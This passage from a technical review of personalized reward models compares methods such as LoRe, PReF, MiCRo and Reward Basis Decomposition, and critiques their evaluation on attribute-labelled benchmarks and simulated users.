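The arbitrary axes are mostly harmless for few-shot adaptation, because a new user's best-fitting reward is the same in every basis. They matter when the fit penalizes large weights, as PReF does for new users. Suppose the columns of V are (10, 0) and (0, 1), where the first coordinate is length and the second is warmth. A taste for length of 1 then needs a weight of only 0.1, while an equal taste for warmth needs a weight of 1, so a squared penalty is a hundred times smaller for length. With only five or ten comparisons, the fit will tend to attribute the user's choices to length. Reward Basis Decomposition avoids this by penalizing V δ_u, which is the same in every basis, instead of δ_u.

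### What further assumptions can add

To get particular axes, a researcher has to prefer some bases to others for reasons other than how well they predict choices.

| Requirement | What it assumes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Perpendicular columns of length 1 | The qualities are perpendicular in the embedding | Any rotation |
| Perpendicular columns and uncorrelated weights | Also, liking one quality doesn't go with liking another, and tastes for some qualities vary more than for others | Signs |
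| Non-negative weights that sum to one | Everybody is a blend of a few types of user | How extreme the types are, unless pure examples exist |
| Sparse weights | Each user cares about few qualities | Order, signs and lengths of the columns |
| Varimax rotation | Each user cares about few qualities, and these are perpendicular | Order and signs |

LoRe requires each user's weights to be non-negative and sum to one, which rules out the most natural description of the three users. Its columns can't be length and warmth, because Ben's weight on length is negative and Ana's weights sum to two. They could instead be (1, 1) and (−1, 1), which are Ana's and Ben's own rewards. LoRe's columns therefore tend to describe types of people, such as "likes long, warm answers", rather than qualities of responses. These types aren't unique, because the columns (2, 1) and (−2, 1) also satisfy the constraints,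 although no user is that extreme. A researcher could choose between the possible columns by assuming that the data include a pure example of each type and taking the least extreme columns that still cover every user, but LoRe's objective includes no such rule.

Sign constraints also affect how many columns a method needs. With one column v, LoRe must give every user the weight 1, so people who disagree about v get the same reward. Adding the column −v fixes this, because a user with weights a and 1 − a on the two columns has the reward (2a − 1)v, which ranges from −v to v. Longer columns extend the range as far as needed. A single signed weight on v can produce the same rewards. In a simulation by Eldagla and colleagues in which users wanted opposite things, one column with signed weights and two with non-negative weights were almost equally accurate. In general, K columns with signed weights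 require K + 1 with non-negative weights, because K + 1 corners are enough to enclose any finite group of users in K dimensions, as a triangle can enclose any finite set of points in a plane. So the number of columns that LoRe selects isn't a count of the considerations behind people's choices, and it isn't directly comparable with the number in a signed model.

Singular value decomposition produces principal axes, which depend on how tastes are correlated. Suppose that tastes for length and warmth vary equally between users, and that people who like longer answers are more likely to like warmer ones. The principal axes are then "longer and warmer" and "longer and colder", however weak the correlation. If the two tastes are uncorrelated but still vary equally, every pair of perpendicular axes fits equally well, and sampling noise determines which pair the method returns. The method returns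 length and warmth only when the two tastes are uncorrelated and one varies more than the other.

The axes also depend on what a researcher decomposes. Shenfeld and colleagues take principal components of their learned reward functions across a set of responses before trying to name any axes. This orders the axes by how much responses differ, as in Decomposed Reward Models. The result also depends on the arbitrary scale of the functions, since multiplying one of them by ten can make it the first component. Eldagla and colleagues recommend decomposing the user deviations V δ_u instead. These don't depend on the basis, and their largest axis is the one on which users disagree most.

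They then recommend a varimax rotation, a technique from factor analysis. It turns the perpendicular axes until the squared weights are as unequal as possible, so that each user has a few large weights and many small ones. Suppose four users have deviations in (length, warmth) of (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Disagreement is equally large in every direction, so the principal axes are arbitrary. Varimax correctly picks length and warmth, because the squared weights on those axes are all ones and zeros, whereas on axes turned by 45 degrees they are all one half.

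Now suppose that everybody cares about both qualities, and the deviations are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Along length and warmth, every squared weight is 1, which is the worst possible result for varimax. Along the diagonal axes, each squared weight is 2 or 0, so varimax returns "longer and warmer" and "longer and colder". Only the people have changed from the previous case. Barreto and colleagues use similar simulated users, who like or dislike each of 13 features with equal strength.

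A direct penalty on the number or size of non-zero weights makes much the same assumption but doesn't require the axes to be perpendicular, which helps if, say, longer answers also tend to be warmer in the embedding. Eldagla and colleagues propose encouraging sparsity in LoRe as future work. The most common penalty, the sum of the absolute weights, would have no effect because LoRe's weights always sum to one. LoRe would need a different penalty or would have to drop that constraint.

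Held-out accuracy can test only some of these requirements. If non-negative weights prevent a model from representing opposed users, its predictions will be less accurate. A rotation doesn't change predictions, so a researcher who claims that varimax has found the considerations people actually use needs evidence from outside the preference pairs.

### How many raters, and how many choices from each

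Even if only the predictions matter, a researcher with a fixed budget has to decide whether to collect many choices from a few people or a few choices from many. Barreto and colleagues analyse this using m raters who each judge n pairs. They take a model chosen in advance and bound the difference between its average loss on these data and its true average loss over the whole population. With the loss rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the difference is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no larger than

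(1/3m) × [g + √(g² + 18gm(A/n + B))], where g = ln(2/δ).

A is the within-rater variance: how much the loss varies from pair to pair for the same person. B is the between-rater variance: how much the average loss differs from one person to another. (The δ here is the permitted probability of failure, not a user deviation.)

The formula follows from treating each rater's average loss as one observation with variance A/n + B. More pairs from the same rater reduce A/n by averaging out the differences between pairs, but they do not change B. Barreto and colleagues then apply Bernstein's inequality, a standard limit on how far the average of m independent observations can stray from its expected value.

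Suppose that a researcher can afford 10,000 choices, with δ = 0.05, A = 0.04 and B = 0.01.

| Raters | Choices from each | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.043 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.011 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.006 |
| 100 | Unlimited | 0.042 |

With 100 raters, increasing the number of choices per rater from 100 to infinity improves the bound by about 0.0005. The remaining error comes from which people were sampled. If Anas make up half of the population but 60 of the 100 raters, we would overestimate their share even if we measured each rater perfectly, and only adding raters can correct this.

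For any fixed budget, the bound is smallest with one choice per rater. Barreto and colleagues present this as a guide to allocating resources and acknowledge that so many raters may not be feasible. A more basic problem with following it to fit a shared basis is that data with one choice per person are effectively anonymous and so, by Shirali and colleagues' proof, can't reliably reveal how users differ. The bound doesn't conflict with this, because it concerns how accurately the data measure a given model's loss, not whether they contain enough information to find a good model. A second bound in Barreto and colleagues' paper covers choosing the best model from a set. It grows with the logarithm of the number of meaningfully different models, so a basis with many columns and users needs more data. This bound also concerns prediction and doesn't guarantee that anyone can recover the axes.

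PReF needs nearly the opposite kind of dataset, one in which many users have judged each pair, because its singular value decomposition compares users on the pairs they share. PRISM's original choices hardly overlap, so Shenfeld and colleagues had a language model play the participants instead, with 50 simulated users for each pair. This produced about 110,000 choices but filled only 3% of the user-by-pair matrix.

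Overlap is valuable because when Ana and Ben choose differently between the same two responses, the difference can't be due to the responses. LoRe and Reward Basis Decomposition rely on the embedding to make different pairs comparable, so they can run on data without overlap. PReF's likelihood stage could too, in principle, but it would lose the starting values that made it stable.

A compromise would be to have 200 people each judge 50 pairs from a common pool of 200, which again makes 10,000 choices and gives 50 judgements of every pair. Barreto and colleagues' formula gives 0.027 for 200 raters, but it assumes each rater's pairs are a fresh sample. With a common pool the true uncertainty would be larger, since 200 pairs may represent the full range of prompts and responses poorly. Community Alignment partly meets both needs, because it combines thousands of annotators with shared prompts.

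## Tests of unlabelled components on attribute-labelled benchmarks

Attribute labels can provide evidence from outside the preference pairs about what a recovered component means. Researchers learn the components from choices alone, then score each one on test pairs grouped by a named attribute. Some components predict these attributes well, and a few labelled examples are enough to combine components usefully. But random directions can achieve much of the same gain, and the tests measure adaptation to a stated purpose more than to a person.

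### How the benchmarks define an attribute

Luo and colleagues tested Decomposed Reward Models on two benchmarks. RewardBench groups its pairs into chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning tasks. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) introduced the other benchmark, RPR (Reasonable Preference Reversal), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*. They used GPT-4 Turbo to generate prompts with two responses and two criteria, each favouring a different response. In one example, the prompt is to write an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The first criterion is the use of verified nutritional and historical facts, and the second is a focus on the economic impact on the food industry.

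In a small check, people who saw the criterion agreed with 97% of the labels. Nine models that weren't given the criterion scored between 0.49 and 0.52 on the whole test set, because each pair is counted twice, once with each response as the preferred one. Scores within a single category can be further from 0.5. For example, a model that always prefers the more factual response will score high on factual accuracy and low on creativity.

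### The best of a hundred components

Luo and colleagues separately tested each of the top 100 reward vectors from their decomposition and compared them with a single reward head trained on the same pairs and embeddings. The table gives the accuracy of the single head and of the best component in each category, with the component's number in brackets.

| Category | Gemma-2B, single head | Gemma-2B, best component | Llama3-8B, single head | Llama3-8B, best component |
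|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humour | 0.690 | 0.964 (9) | 0.893 | 0.952 (7, 37) |
| User-friendliness | 0.506 | 0.798 (9, 26) | 0.719 | 0.899 (10) |
| Storytelling | 0.662 | 0.825 (12) | 0.838 | 0.912 (5) |
| Linguistic creativity | 0.817 | 0.885 (12) | 0.875 | 0.981 (37) |
| Scientific rigour | 0.881 | 0.881 (34) | 0.940 | 0.964 (0) |
| Chat | 0.944 | 0.950 (0) | 0.983 | 0.986 (0) |
| Hard chat | 0.467 | 0.660 (3) | 0.684 | 0.695 (3) |
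| Safety | 0.759 | 0.745 (0, 8) | 0.868 | 0.886 (0) |
| Reasoning | 0.759 | 0.821 (32) | 0.912 | 0.923 (0) |

The best-component figures are biased upwards because the same test pairs are used to choose the best component and to score it. The humour scores are consistent with a category of 84 pairs. If 100 independent heads guessed at random on 84 pairs, the best would score about 0.64, so luck alone can't explain a score of 0.964. The smaller margins are less convincing. With Llama3-8B, the best component beat the single head on humour by five pairs, 80 to 75. If 100 independent heads each had a true accuracy of 0.893, the single head's score, the best would typically get about 81 right.

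Choosing the component on half the pairs and scoring it on the other half would remove this bias. It would also help to compare the component with the best of a hundred random directions, chosen the same way, since many directions in a reward model's embedding may predict humour better than chance.

Even if reliable, a score of 0.964 wouldn't establish that component 9 measures humour. With Gemma-2B it is also the joint best on user-friendliness, and component 12 leads on both storytelling and linguistic creativity. Component 9 might reflect an informal tone, which would help with both humour and user-friendliness. Before calling it a humour dimension, we would also want to see it score near chance on unrelated qualities, which a list of the best component for each attribute can't show. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine each head by hand to identify its attribute.

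### Combining components from a few examples

The second experiment was closer to how a developer might use the method. Luo and colleagues drew 5 labelled pairs from an RPR category, or 15 from a RewardBench category, and used them to weight 100 heads. The rule comes from Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, a method known as HyRe that reweights an ensemble of trained heads using one to five examples. If Lᵢ is head i's average Bradley–Terry loss on the examples, its weight is

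kᵢ = exp(−Lᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(−Lⱼ).

The adapted reward is the weighted sum of the heads. Luo and colleagues first normalize the embeddings so that samples with very large values don't dominate the loss.

Suppose Ben, who likes short answers, makes one comparison, and a head that rewards brevity scores his choice 2 points above the alternative. The head's loss is 0.13, and exp(−0.13) is 0.88, the probability it gave to Ben's choice. The opposite head, which rewards length, gets 0.12, so the net weight on brevity is 0.76 before dividing by the total. More comparisons exactly like this one would not change the weights, because Lᵢ is an average. A standard Bayesian update would add up the losses, so the weights would favour brevity over length more strongly with each comparison.

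Because every component appears with both signs, the adapted reward head can be approximated from m, the mean embedding difference of the few examples. For a small gap t, log σ(t) ≈ −log 2 + t/2, so exp(−L) is about ½(1 + v·m/2) for a head v and ½(1 − v·m/2) for its negative. The net weight on the component is proportional to the difference between these, v·m/2. Since the components are perpendicular, summing (v·m)v over all 50 gives the part of m that lies in the space they span, which is roughly the adapted reward head.

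Random directions might work for the same reason, since a random set of heads also preserves part of m. Luo and colleagues tested random heads with entries drawn from either a uniform or a Gaussian distribution. The table shows the better kind for each model and benchmark, except for the chat model, for which they report only uniform heads.

| Embeddings | Benchmark | Single head | Random heads | Components | Share of the gain from random heads |
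|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B reward model | RPR | 0.714 | 0.848 | 0.900 | 72% |
| Gemma-2B reward model | RewardBench | 0.733 | 0.787 | 0.814 | 67% |
| Llama3-8B reward model | RPR | 0.844 | 0.875 | 0.931 | 36% |
| Llama3-8B reward model | RewardBench | 0.871 | 0.868 | 0.885 | None |
| gemma-2-9b-it chat model | RPR | 0.746 | 0.630 | 0.796 | None |
| gemma-2-9b-it chat model | RewardBench | 0.759 | 0.770 | 0.830 | 15% |

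The components beat random heads in every row, so they are a better set of directions than an arbitrary one. But on RPR with Gemma-2B, most of the improvement over a single head comes from having many directions and five labelled examples. The kind of random head matters a lot here, as Gaussian heads reached only 0.771, or 31% of the gain. The comparison may also slightly favour the components, because their heads come in opposite pairs and Luo and colleagues mention no pairing for the random heads. Without pairing, the weighted sum also includes the plain total of the heads, which does not depend on the examples.

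A more informative baseline would use m itself as the reward head, without the components. If it did as well, the decomposition would be unnecessary for adaptation. If it did worse, the components would be filtering out noise that averaging five examples can't remove.

The gain on RewardBench with Llama3-8B is only 0.014. Hard chat rose from 0.684 to 0.755, while the other three categories fell slightly. The single-head baseline for this model differs by 0.009 between the paper's two RewardBench tables.

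For the chat model, Luo and colleagues' table shows that the components beat the trained single head by 9.4% on RewardBench and 6.7% on RPR. Their text gives these improvements as 7.8% and 26%, which are the margins over random heads in the table. The error matters most on RPR, where random heads did much worse than the single head.

An ensemble of trained heads in the style of Lee and colleagues scored 0.721 on RPR with Gemma-2B, barely above the single head, with a standard deviation of 0.000 across 20 sets of examples. The heads had probably become so similar that weighting them differently hardly mattered. When the heads were components instead, accuracy stopped improving at around 100 heads. With only three examples, the results were unstable, and fewer heads sometimes worked better.

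Luo and colleagues interpret the weights as evidence about how attributes are related. The weights for storytelling correlated at about 0.87 with those for humour and for linguistic creativity, and at −0.35 with those for scientific rigour. If the approximation above holds, these correlations mainly reflect whether the test pairs in two categories differ in similar directions. For GPT-4 Turbo, a funny response may resemble a good story even if the same people don't want both.

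### Learning a mixture of heads from choices

Principal components ignore who won each pair, so a method that learns several heads from the choices might be expected to do better. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, model each choice as coming from one of K hidden groups:

P(A preferred to B) = Σₖ fₖ(x) σ(rₖ(x,A) − rₖ(x,B)).

Each group k has its own linear reward head rₖ. A small network, the router, computes the group weights fₖ(x) from the prompt. The weights are non-negative and sum to one. Unlike a shared reward basis, the model averages probabilities instead of rewards, and it doesn't use user identifiers.

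In their main test, Shen and colleagues trained the heads on RPR and on HelpSteer2, which has ratings for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They turned each attribute's ratings into binary choices, removed pairs on which all the attributes agreed, and mixed the rest. The training data omit attribute names, but one attribute determines each choice, as the model assumes. Choices made by people who weigh several qualities at once would fit that assumption less well.

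Choosing the best head for each attribute on the test set gave an average accuracy of 0.921 on RPR and 0.811 on HelpSteer2. To choose heads without test labels, Shen and colleagues wrote the desired criterion into the prompt and retrained the router on 50 examples per attribute. For each example, they multiplied every head's current weight by exp(−loss/τ), where a smaller τ makes the update sharper, and trained the router to reproduce the result. Average accuracy fell to 0.822 on RPR and 0.783 on HelpSteer2. Part of the drop may come from imperfect routing, but it shows how much higher a best-head score can be than the accuracy of a usable system.

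On HelpSteer2, the single head scored 0.763, only 0.02 below the routed mixture. On RPR it scored 0.659, and Shen and colleagues describe the best heads' advantage there as a 40% improvement. But this single head was trained on RPR's choices, which deliberately contradict each other. A single head trained on preference-700K, a large collection of ordinary preference data, scored 0.800 on the same test set, and the routed mixture trained on that collection scored 0.811. Most of the gain on RPR therefore disappears when the training choices are not built from opposing attributes.

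### A retest in 2026

Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, retested MiCRo and HyRe, but not Decomposed Reward Models. They trained both on preference-700K and adapted them to seven RPR attributes with 50 examples each. MiCRo gained 9.4 percentage points but reached only 53.3%, and HyRe gained 6.0 and reached 49.5%. MiCRo's router gave nearly equal weight to every head, and the heads performed almost identically. MiCRo's training objective encourages equal weights by penalising uneven ones.

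Wang and colleagues kept the architecture but changed the penalties. The new penalties encourage sending each prompt to few heads, using all the heads across a batch, and keeping the heads' reward gaps uncorrelated. This sparse mixture gained 25.8 points and reached 72.1%.

The low starting accuracies suggest that these models, unlike Shen and colleagues' router, were not given the criterion. The single head scored 85.9% on factual accuracy and 18.5% on creativity, as we would expect from a head that gives higher scores to factual responses. Reversing its sign would raise its creativity score from 18.5% to 81.5%. The table applies this calculation to Wang and colleagues' published scores, using the better sign for each attribute, which a developer could usually identify from 50 examples.

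| Model and training data | Single head | Single head, better sign | MiCRo | HyRe | Sparse mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B, preference-700K | 45.1% | 72.6% | 53.3% | 49.5% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, preference-700K | 43.7% | 75.3% | 46.7% | 47.9% | 80.2% |
| Llama3.2-3B, LMArena | 62.9% | 76.3% | 76.4% | 80.0% | 79.2% |

In the first row, one head with a choice of sign does as well as the sparse mixture's 20 heads. The router, like LoRe, can't use negative weights, so it needs separate heads that already rank responses differently. The sparse mixture still has a clear advantage with Qwen3-8B. On LMArena data (votes between chat models), HyRe is slightly ahead.

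Sign reversal explains much less of Luo and colleagues' results. Their single heads were right at least half the time in every category except hard chat with Gemma-2B, so reversing them would rarely help. Their baselines are high enough that the models were probably given the criterion, but the paper doesn't specify this.

### Adapting to a purpose or to a person

All five or fifty examples in an RPR category reward the same quality, but a person's choices are less uniform. Ana may want humour in a wedding speech and scientific rigour in a lab report, so her choices would fall into two RPR categories even though her tastes hadn't changed. RewardBench's categories are even further from individual taste, because two people who disagree about almost everything could both want correct answers to reasoning problems.

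High accuracy in these categories therefore shows that a few examples can identify what a particular task requires, but not that weights learned from Ana's choices about speeches would predict her choices about lab reports. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their tests rely on explicit criteria and partly synthetic signals, whereas real users often don't state their intentions.

Pitis and colleagues came closer to testing on an individual's preferences. They wrote five user profiles and had GPT-4 Turbo label the whole RPR test set according to each. A model given no profile agreed with 52.8% of the labels. Agreement rose to 63.7% with a profile that GPT-4 Turbo inferred from two labelled comparisons, and to 76.2% with one inferred from 32. With the true profile, it was 80.3%. The method infers a written description instead of weights on latent dimensions, but it must apply one set of tastes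 to many kinds of prompt.

Wang and colleagues also adapted their models to five simulated users, each defined by a different weighting of ten existing reward models. MiCRo, which had gained 9.4 points on RPR attributes, lost 0.9 points on these users. The sparse mixture gained 2.5 points, a tenth of its gain on attributes. The single head already predicted 92.4% of these users' choices without adaptation, so there was little room for improvement.

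## Experiments with simulated users whose preferences are known

If a model predicts only 65% of a real user's choices, the reward basis may lack something that matters to her, her weights may be estimated incorrectly, or she may choose inconsistently. Simulated users remove this ambiguity because researchers set their preferences and can compare them with what a method recovers. Shared reward bases usually do well in these tests, and often beat a single reward model after only ten or so comparisons from a new user. But most simulated users are built to satisfy the methods' assumptions, and few of the experiments check whether the recovered directions match those used to simulate the users.

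### GPT-4o as a user with two traits

Shenfeld and colleagues tested PReF on a dataset they call Attributes, which has seven attributes (length, formality, humour, engagement, politeness, enthusiasm and confidence), each with two opposite traits, such as verbose and concise. Each simulated user prefers two traits from different attributes, which gives 84 possible users. To play each user, GPT-4o was instructed to prefer, for example, formal and concise responses, and it chose between two responses to each of 100 prompts. It judged every pair in both orders, and the researchers averaged the two answers. GPT-4o also wrote the responses, with instructions to display traits from the same list.

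The researchers held out a fifth of the users and a fifth of the pairs, so the test covers only about 17 users and 20 pairs. Each trait belongs to 12 of the 84 users, so a held-out user's traits almost always appear among the training users, but in different combinations.

| Answers from the new user | PReF | VPL | PAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 78% | 56% |
| 10 | 83% | 80% | 59% |
| 20 | 85% | 80% | 61% |

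The paper describes these numbers inconsistently. The text calls them AUC-ROC, the chance that the model gives a higher score gap to a pair whose first response won than to a pair whose first response lost. The caption calls them win rates, or how often a judge preferred a personalized response to an ordinary one. A score of 50% means no benefit on either measure, so PAL barely works here. PReF and VPL are level after five answers, and only PReF keeps improving after ten.

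PReF is efficient partly because, after each answer, it asks about the pair whose outcome is hardest to predict from the answers so far. Let φ be the difference between two responses in the learned reward functions. The uncertainty about a pair is proportional to √(φᵀH⁻¹φ), where H is the sum of σ′(gap)φφᵀ over the questions already asked, plus a small constant β on the diagonal. Suppose Ana has judged four pairs that differ by one unit of length, all of them close calls, and β is 0.5. Then H is 1.5 for length and 0.5 for warmth, so the uncertainty is 0.82 for another length question and 1.41 for a warmth question, and PReF asks about warmth. Shenfeld and colleagues found that 15 questions chosen this way were as useful as more than 40 random ones. They don't specify whether VPL and PAL also received well-chosen questions in the comparison above.

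PReF's AUC-ROC was 10–15% higher than a single reward model's when new users had given fewer than ten answers. A separate reward model for each user needed over 500 comparisons to reach full performance.

Results varied more across ten random seeds when the researchers removed either the singular value decomposition or the penalty on user weights. Removing the decomposition especially affected predictions for new users, so a single run from random starting values would be weak evidence about how well a shared basis can adapt.

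They also varied the number of reward functions in their other simulation, in which GPT-4o plays PRISM participants based on their survey responses. With 40 answers from each new user, accuracy levelled off at around six functions. The singular values of the matrix of choices flattened at about the same point, and the researchers suggest using this to pick the number because it takes little computation. This result doesn't show that people have six considerations, because every extra function adds a weight to estimate from the same 40 answers, so the best number depends partly on how many answers there are. It also depends on how GPT-4o portrays people, which may be simpler than how they actually choose.

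### Users as mixtures of reward models

Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2024), in *PersonalLLM*, built simulated users from reward models rather than having a language model role-play them. They collected responses from eight language models to each of 10,402 open-ended prompts and scored every response with ten existing reward models. Each simulated user is a set of ten weights, and the user's reward for a response is the weighted sum of that response's ten scores. These users disagree more than role-played ones. A majority of them preferred the same response for only about half of the prompts, compared with close to 90% when the researchers prompted a reward model with descriptions of 500 different people.

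The weights come from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random non-negative numbers that sum to one. When its parameter α is very small, nearly all of a user's weight falls on one reward model, and when α is large, every user weights the ten models about equally.

Bose and colleagues tested LoRe on this benchmark. They simulated 1,000 users for training, with 45 comparisons each, and 1,000 new users with nine comparisons each. The table shows accuracy averaged over both groups.

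| Method | α = 0.001 | α = 0.01 | α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing reward model, unchanged | 77.3% | 77.9% | 83.2% |
| One shared reward, fitted to all users | 86.4% | 87.5% | 93.2% |
| VPL | 86.5% | 89.0% | 92.4% |
| PAL | 85.7% | 86.6% | 91.7% |
| LoRe | 93.8% | 94.1% | 96.0% |

LoRe makes about 50% fewer errors than the shared reward when users differ most and about 40% fewer when they are most alike. It does almost as well on new users as on those in the training data, with 93.3% against 94.3% at α = 0.001.

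Eldagla and colleagues later found a preprocessing fault in LoRe's released code, but it is unclear whether it affected these figures. The published standard deviations for two rival methods, VPL and PAL, are identical in all nine columns of the original table, which is very unlikely for different methods and suggests a copying error.

At α = 0.001, about 96% of the users put more than 99% of their weight on a single reward model, so the 1,000 new users have little more than ten distinct tastes, all of which appear many times in the training data. The nine comparisons only have to identify which of the ten a user has. Even at α = 0.1, which Bose and colleagues call near uniform, about 77% of users give one reward model more than half of their weight. *PAFO* (2026), a paper on fairness in personalized reward models, still uses the most extreme setting, simulating 100 users with α = 0.001.

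The comparisons are also easy because each one pairs the response the user scores highest out of eight with the one they score lowest, so the model never has to predict a close choice. This helps every method, including the shared reward, and may explain why all the accuracies are so much higher than people's own consistency would allow.

### Personas with known directions

For Attributes, Shenfeld and colleagues had GPT-4 name the recovered dimensions, and some of the names resembled the planted attributes. But neither Attributes nor the PersonalLLM test measures how close a recovered direction is to the true one. Eldagla and colleagues made that possible by defining users in the embedding that Reward Basis Decomposition takes as input. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write texts meant to be high or low on each of a set of concepts, and took the mean embedding difference between the high and low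 texts as the concept's vector. Each of 60 personas likes a few of ten concepts and dislikes a few others. To compute a persona's score for a response, they measured how far the response's embedding lies along each concept vector, rescaled these measurements so that all concepts vary equally, and added them up using the persona's weights.

All personas judged the same pool of 1,200 responses. The pool had 20 responses to each of 60 prompts, with one high and one low response for each concept. If each persona had judged only responses written for it, a single direction could have predicted the choices by detecting which response was custom-made. The researchers drew 14,400 preference pairs, discarded any that a persona was nearly indifferent about, and tested the model on prompts it had not seen.

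| Direction used to predict a persona's choices | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Existing reward model | 0.48 |
| One direction fitted to all personas | 0.52 |
| A direction fitted to another persona | 0.58 |
| A direction fitted to that persona | 0.91 |
| The planted direction | 1.00 |

These figures come from one split of the data, and the third is calculated from the reported gap of 0.33 between a persona's own direction and another's. Since other personas' directions average 0.58, some single direction must do about that well for the whole group, so 0.52 slightly understates what a shared reward can achieve. A persona's own direction still has a very large advantage, beating another persona's by 0.40 on average over four seeds.

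A limitation of this test is that a method can score 0.89 just by sorting the personas into two groups. Reward Basis Decomposition reached that score with one column and signed weights. One column v allows only two rankings of the responses, v and its reverse, because the size of a user's weight never changes which response scores higher. The 60 personas, with ten concepts between them, therefore behave almost like two groups with opposite preferences. LoRe, whose weights cannot be negative, scored 0.51 with one column and 0.89 with two. Accuracy stopped improving at about four columns for both methods.

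High accuracy therefore doesn't require finding each persona's own direction. Eldagla and colleagues tested whether each recovered direction was closer to that persona's planted direction than to any other persona's. Reward Basis Decomposition matched only about half of the personas correctly, though this was far above chance and 16 percentage points higher than LoRe's match rate.

Accuracy can be this high when half the matches are wrong partly because similar preference directions agree on most pairs. If embedding differences are equally likely to point in any direction, two preference directions 20 degrees apart disagree on 20/180, or 11%, of pairs. Discarding near-ties lowers this further. Confusing two similar personas would therefore hardly affect predictions, but it would matter to a researcher who wanted to describe how people differ.

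The researchers also varied how far apart the planted directions had to be. As the required separation increased, LoRe's match rate rose steadily, while Reward Basis Decomposition's rose and then fell. Only 11 personas met the strictest requirement, and the results at that level varied too much to establish whether the fall was real.

### A planted signal in real embeddings

Text written to order may be easier to separate than ordinary chat responses, so Eldagla and colleagues ran a second control on the embedding differences from PRISM's real preference pairs. They chose a target direction, removed each difference's existing component along it, and added an artificial preference of a chosen strength. Half of the users preferred the target direction and the other half preferred its opposite. A strength of 1 corresponds to the typical length of a real embedding difference, and each user had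 15 pairs. The table gives the results for a random target direction.

| Strength of the signal | 0 | 0.5 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 0.54 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Accuracy with one direction for everybody | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Accuracy with each user's own direction | 0.54 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Users matched to the correct group | 56% | 99% | 100% |
| Alignment of the basis with the target | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.10 |

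The results were similar when the target was a concept vector for confidence or fluency. Fifteen comparisons per user, about as many as PRISM provides, are therefore enough to find a preference of this kind.

The signal is relatively easy to detect, though. At strength 0.5, it is half as large as everything else that distinguishes two responses, and the model needs to learn only one new direction and each user's sign on it. With the same data, the model could miss a weaker preference or one that divides people into many small groups. Eldagla and colleagues acknowledge this limit, which matters because they use the control to interpret their results on unmodified data.

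The last row shows again that prediction accuracy can be a poor guide to recovery. Making the signal eight times stronger left accuracy unchanged, but the space spanned by the fitted columns contained much less of the planted direction. The paper does not explain why. Possibly, when the signal is very strong, even a small component along the target is enough to predict the choices, so training does little to turn the columns further towards it. If so, a researcher who tried to name those columns would mostly be describing what remained of their random starting values.

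### Raters who like or dislike thirteen text features

Barreto and colleagues defined their raters by features that a program can compute exactly from the text. The 13 features include the length of the response, the average length of its words, the proportions of adjectives and adverbs, how often neighbouring words alliterate, and the share of words that are synonyms of a word in the prompt. They rescaled each feature to a common range and centred it on its median. A rater either likes each feature, with a weight of +1, or dislikes it, with a weight of −1, so there are 2¹³ = 8,192 possible raters. Given two responses from the UltraFeedback dataset, a rater always picks the one with the higher weighted sum of features.

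The model is a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model whose last layer produces several reward functions instead of one. It learns these functions from the choices of 60 raters, without ever receiving the features. The researchers then froze the functions and fitted weights for 500 new raters. With 32 reward functions, accuracy rose as follows.

| Comparisons from each new rater | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 30 | 90 |
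|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.79 |

With fewer than ten comparisons, there is no benefit over a reward model that treats all raters alike, which scores 0.63. Barreto and colleagues point out that a few choices are consistent with many combinations of 13 likes and dislikes. This test is harder than PersonalLLM at α = 0.001, where a new user has one of about ten tastes.

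The researchers also adapted the ordinary reward model, which had been trained without knowing who made each choice. They kept its internal features and fitted a new last layer for each rater from ten comparisons. Accuracy stayed at 0.63, whereas the 32 functions learned with rater identifiers reached 0.71. This suggests that identifiers help a network learn features on which people differ. However, some of the gap may come from the fitting procedure, because the last layer had 1,024 weights to fit instead of 32 and the researchers did little tuning. Another approach kept the language model frozen and learned a small nonlinear network of features together with the new raters' weights. It scored only 0.52 to 0.55 with ten comparisons from each rater and 0.56 to 0.57 with 100.

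Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, both from 2024, performed at about chance when predicting a rater's next choice from ten earlier ones. They may have been choosing the response they would score higher themselves, which has little to do with alliteration or vowels. When Barreto and colleagues replaced these raters with one who cared only about helpfulness, as scored by GPT-4, the two models predicted 62–64% of choices correctly, but Gemini did no better with the ten earlier choices than without them.

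Barreto and colleagues varied how much the raters disagreed by changing the probability that a rater likes each feature. As disagreement increased, the single reward model performed much worse, but the adaptive model's performance hardly dropped as long as it had at least 32 reward functions. It may need more functions than the 13 features that generate all the choices because a network can only approximate features such as the share of synonyms, and extra functions give it more ways to do so. The paper reports only predictions and does not compare the learned functions with the 13 real features, so the experiment is evidence about how well the model adapts to raters but not about whether it recovers those features.

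### Assumptions built into the users

Most of these experiments create users by choosing a few functions and drawing weights for them, so the central assumption of a shared reward basis is true by construction. Sometimes the simulated users match a method's assumptions even more closely. PersonalLLM's weights are non-negative and sum to one, as LoRe requires, and ten columns could represent every user perfectly if the embedding captured the ten reward models. The personas of Eldagla and colleagues have rewards that are linear in the same embedding that the method takes as input. In Attributes, GPT-4o's choices need not follow a weighted sum, but the same seven attributes determine both what users want and how the responses differ.

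These tests can still reveal failures. A method that can't recover preferences of the form it assumes is unlikely to recover more complicated ones, and the persona experiment exposed a weakness in using LoRe with one column. Success is harder to interpret because it doesn't show that people's preferences have the assumed form. If Ana likes long answers about medicine and short ones about cooking, for example, a fixed weight on length would be wrong for both. Zollo and colleagues say they don't claim that their simulated users depict people faithfully. They compare their benchmark to ImageNet, an image-recognition dataset whose tasks are artificial but which helped researchers develop methods that worked elsewhere.

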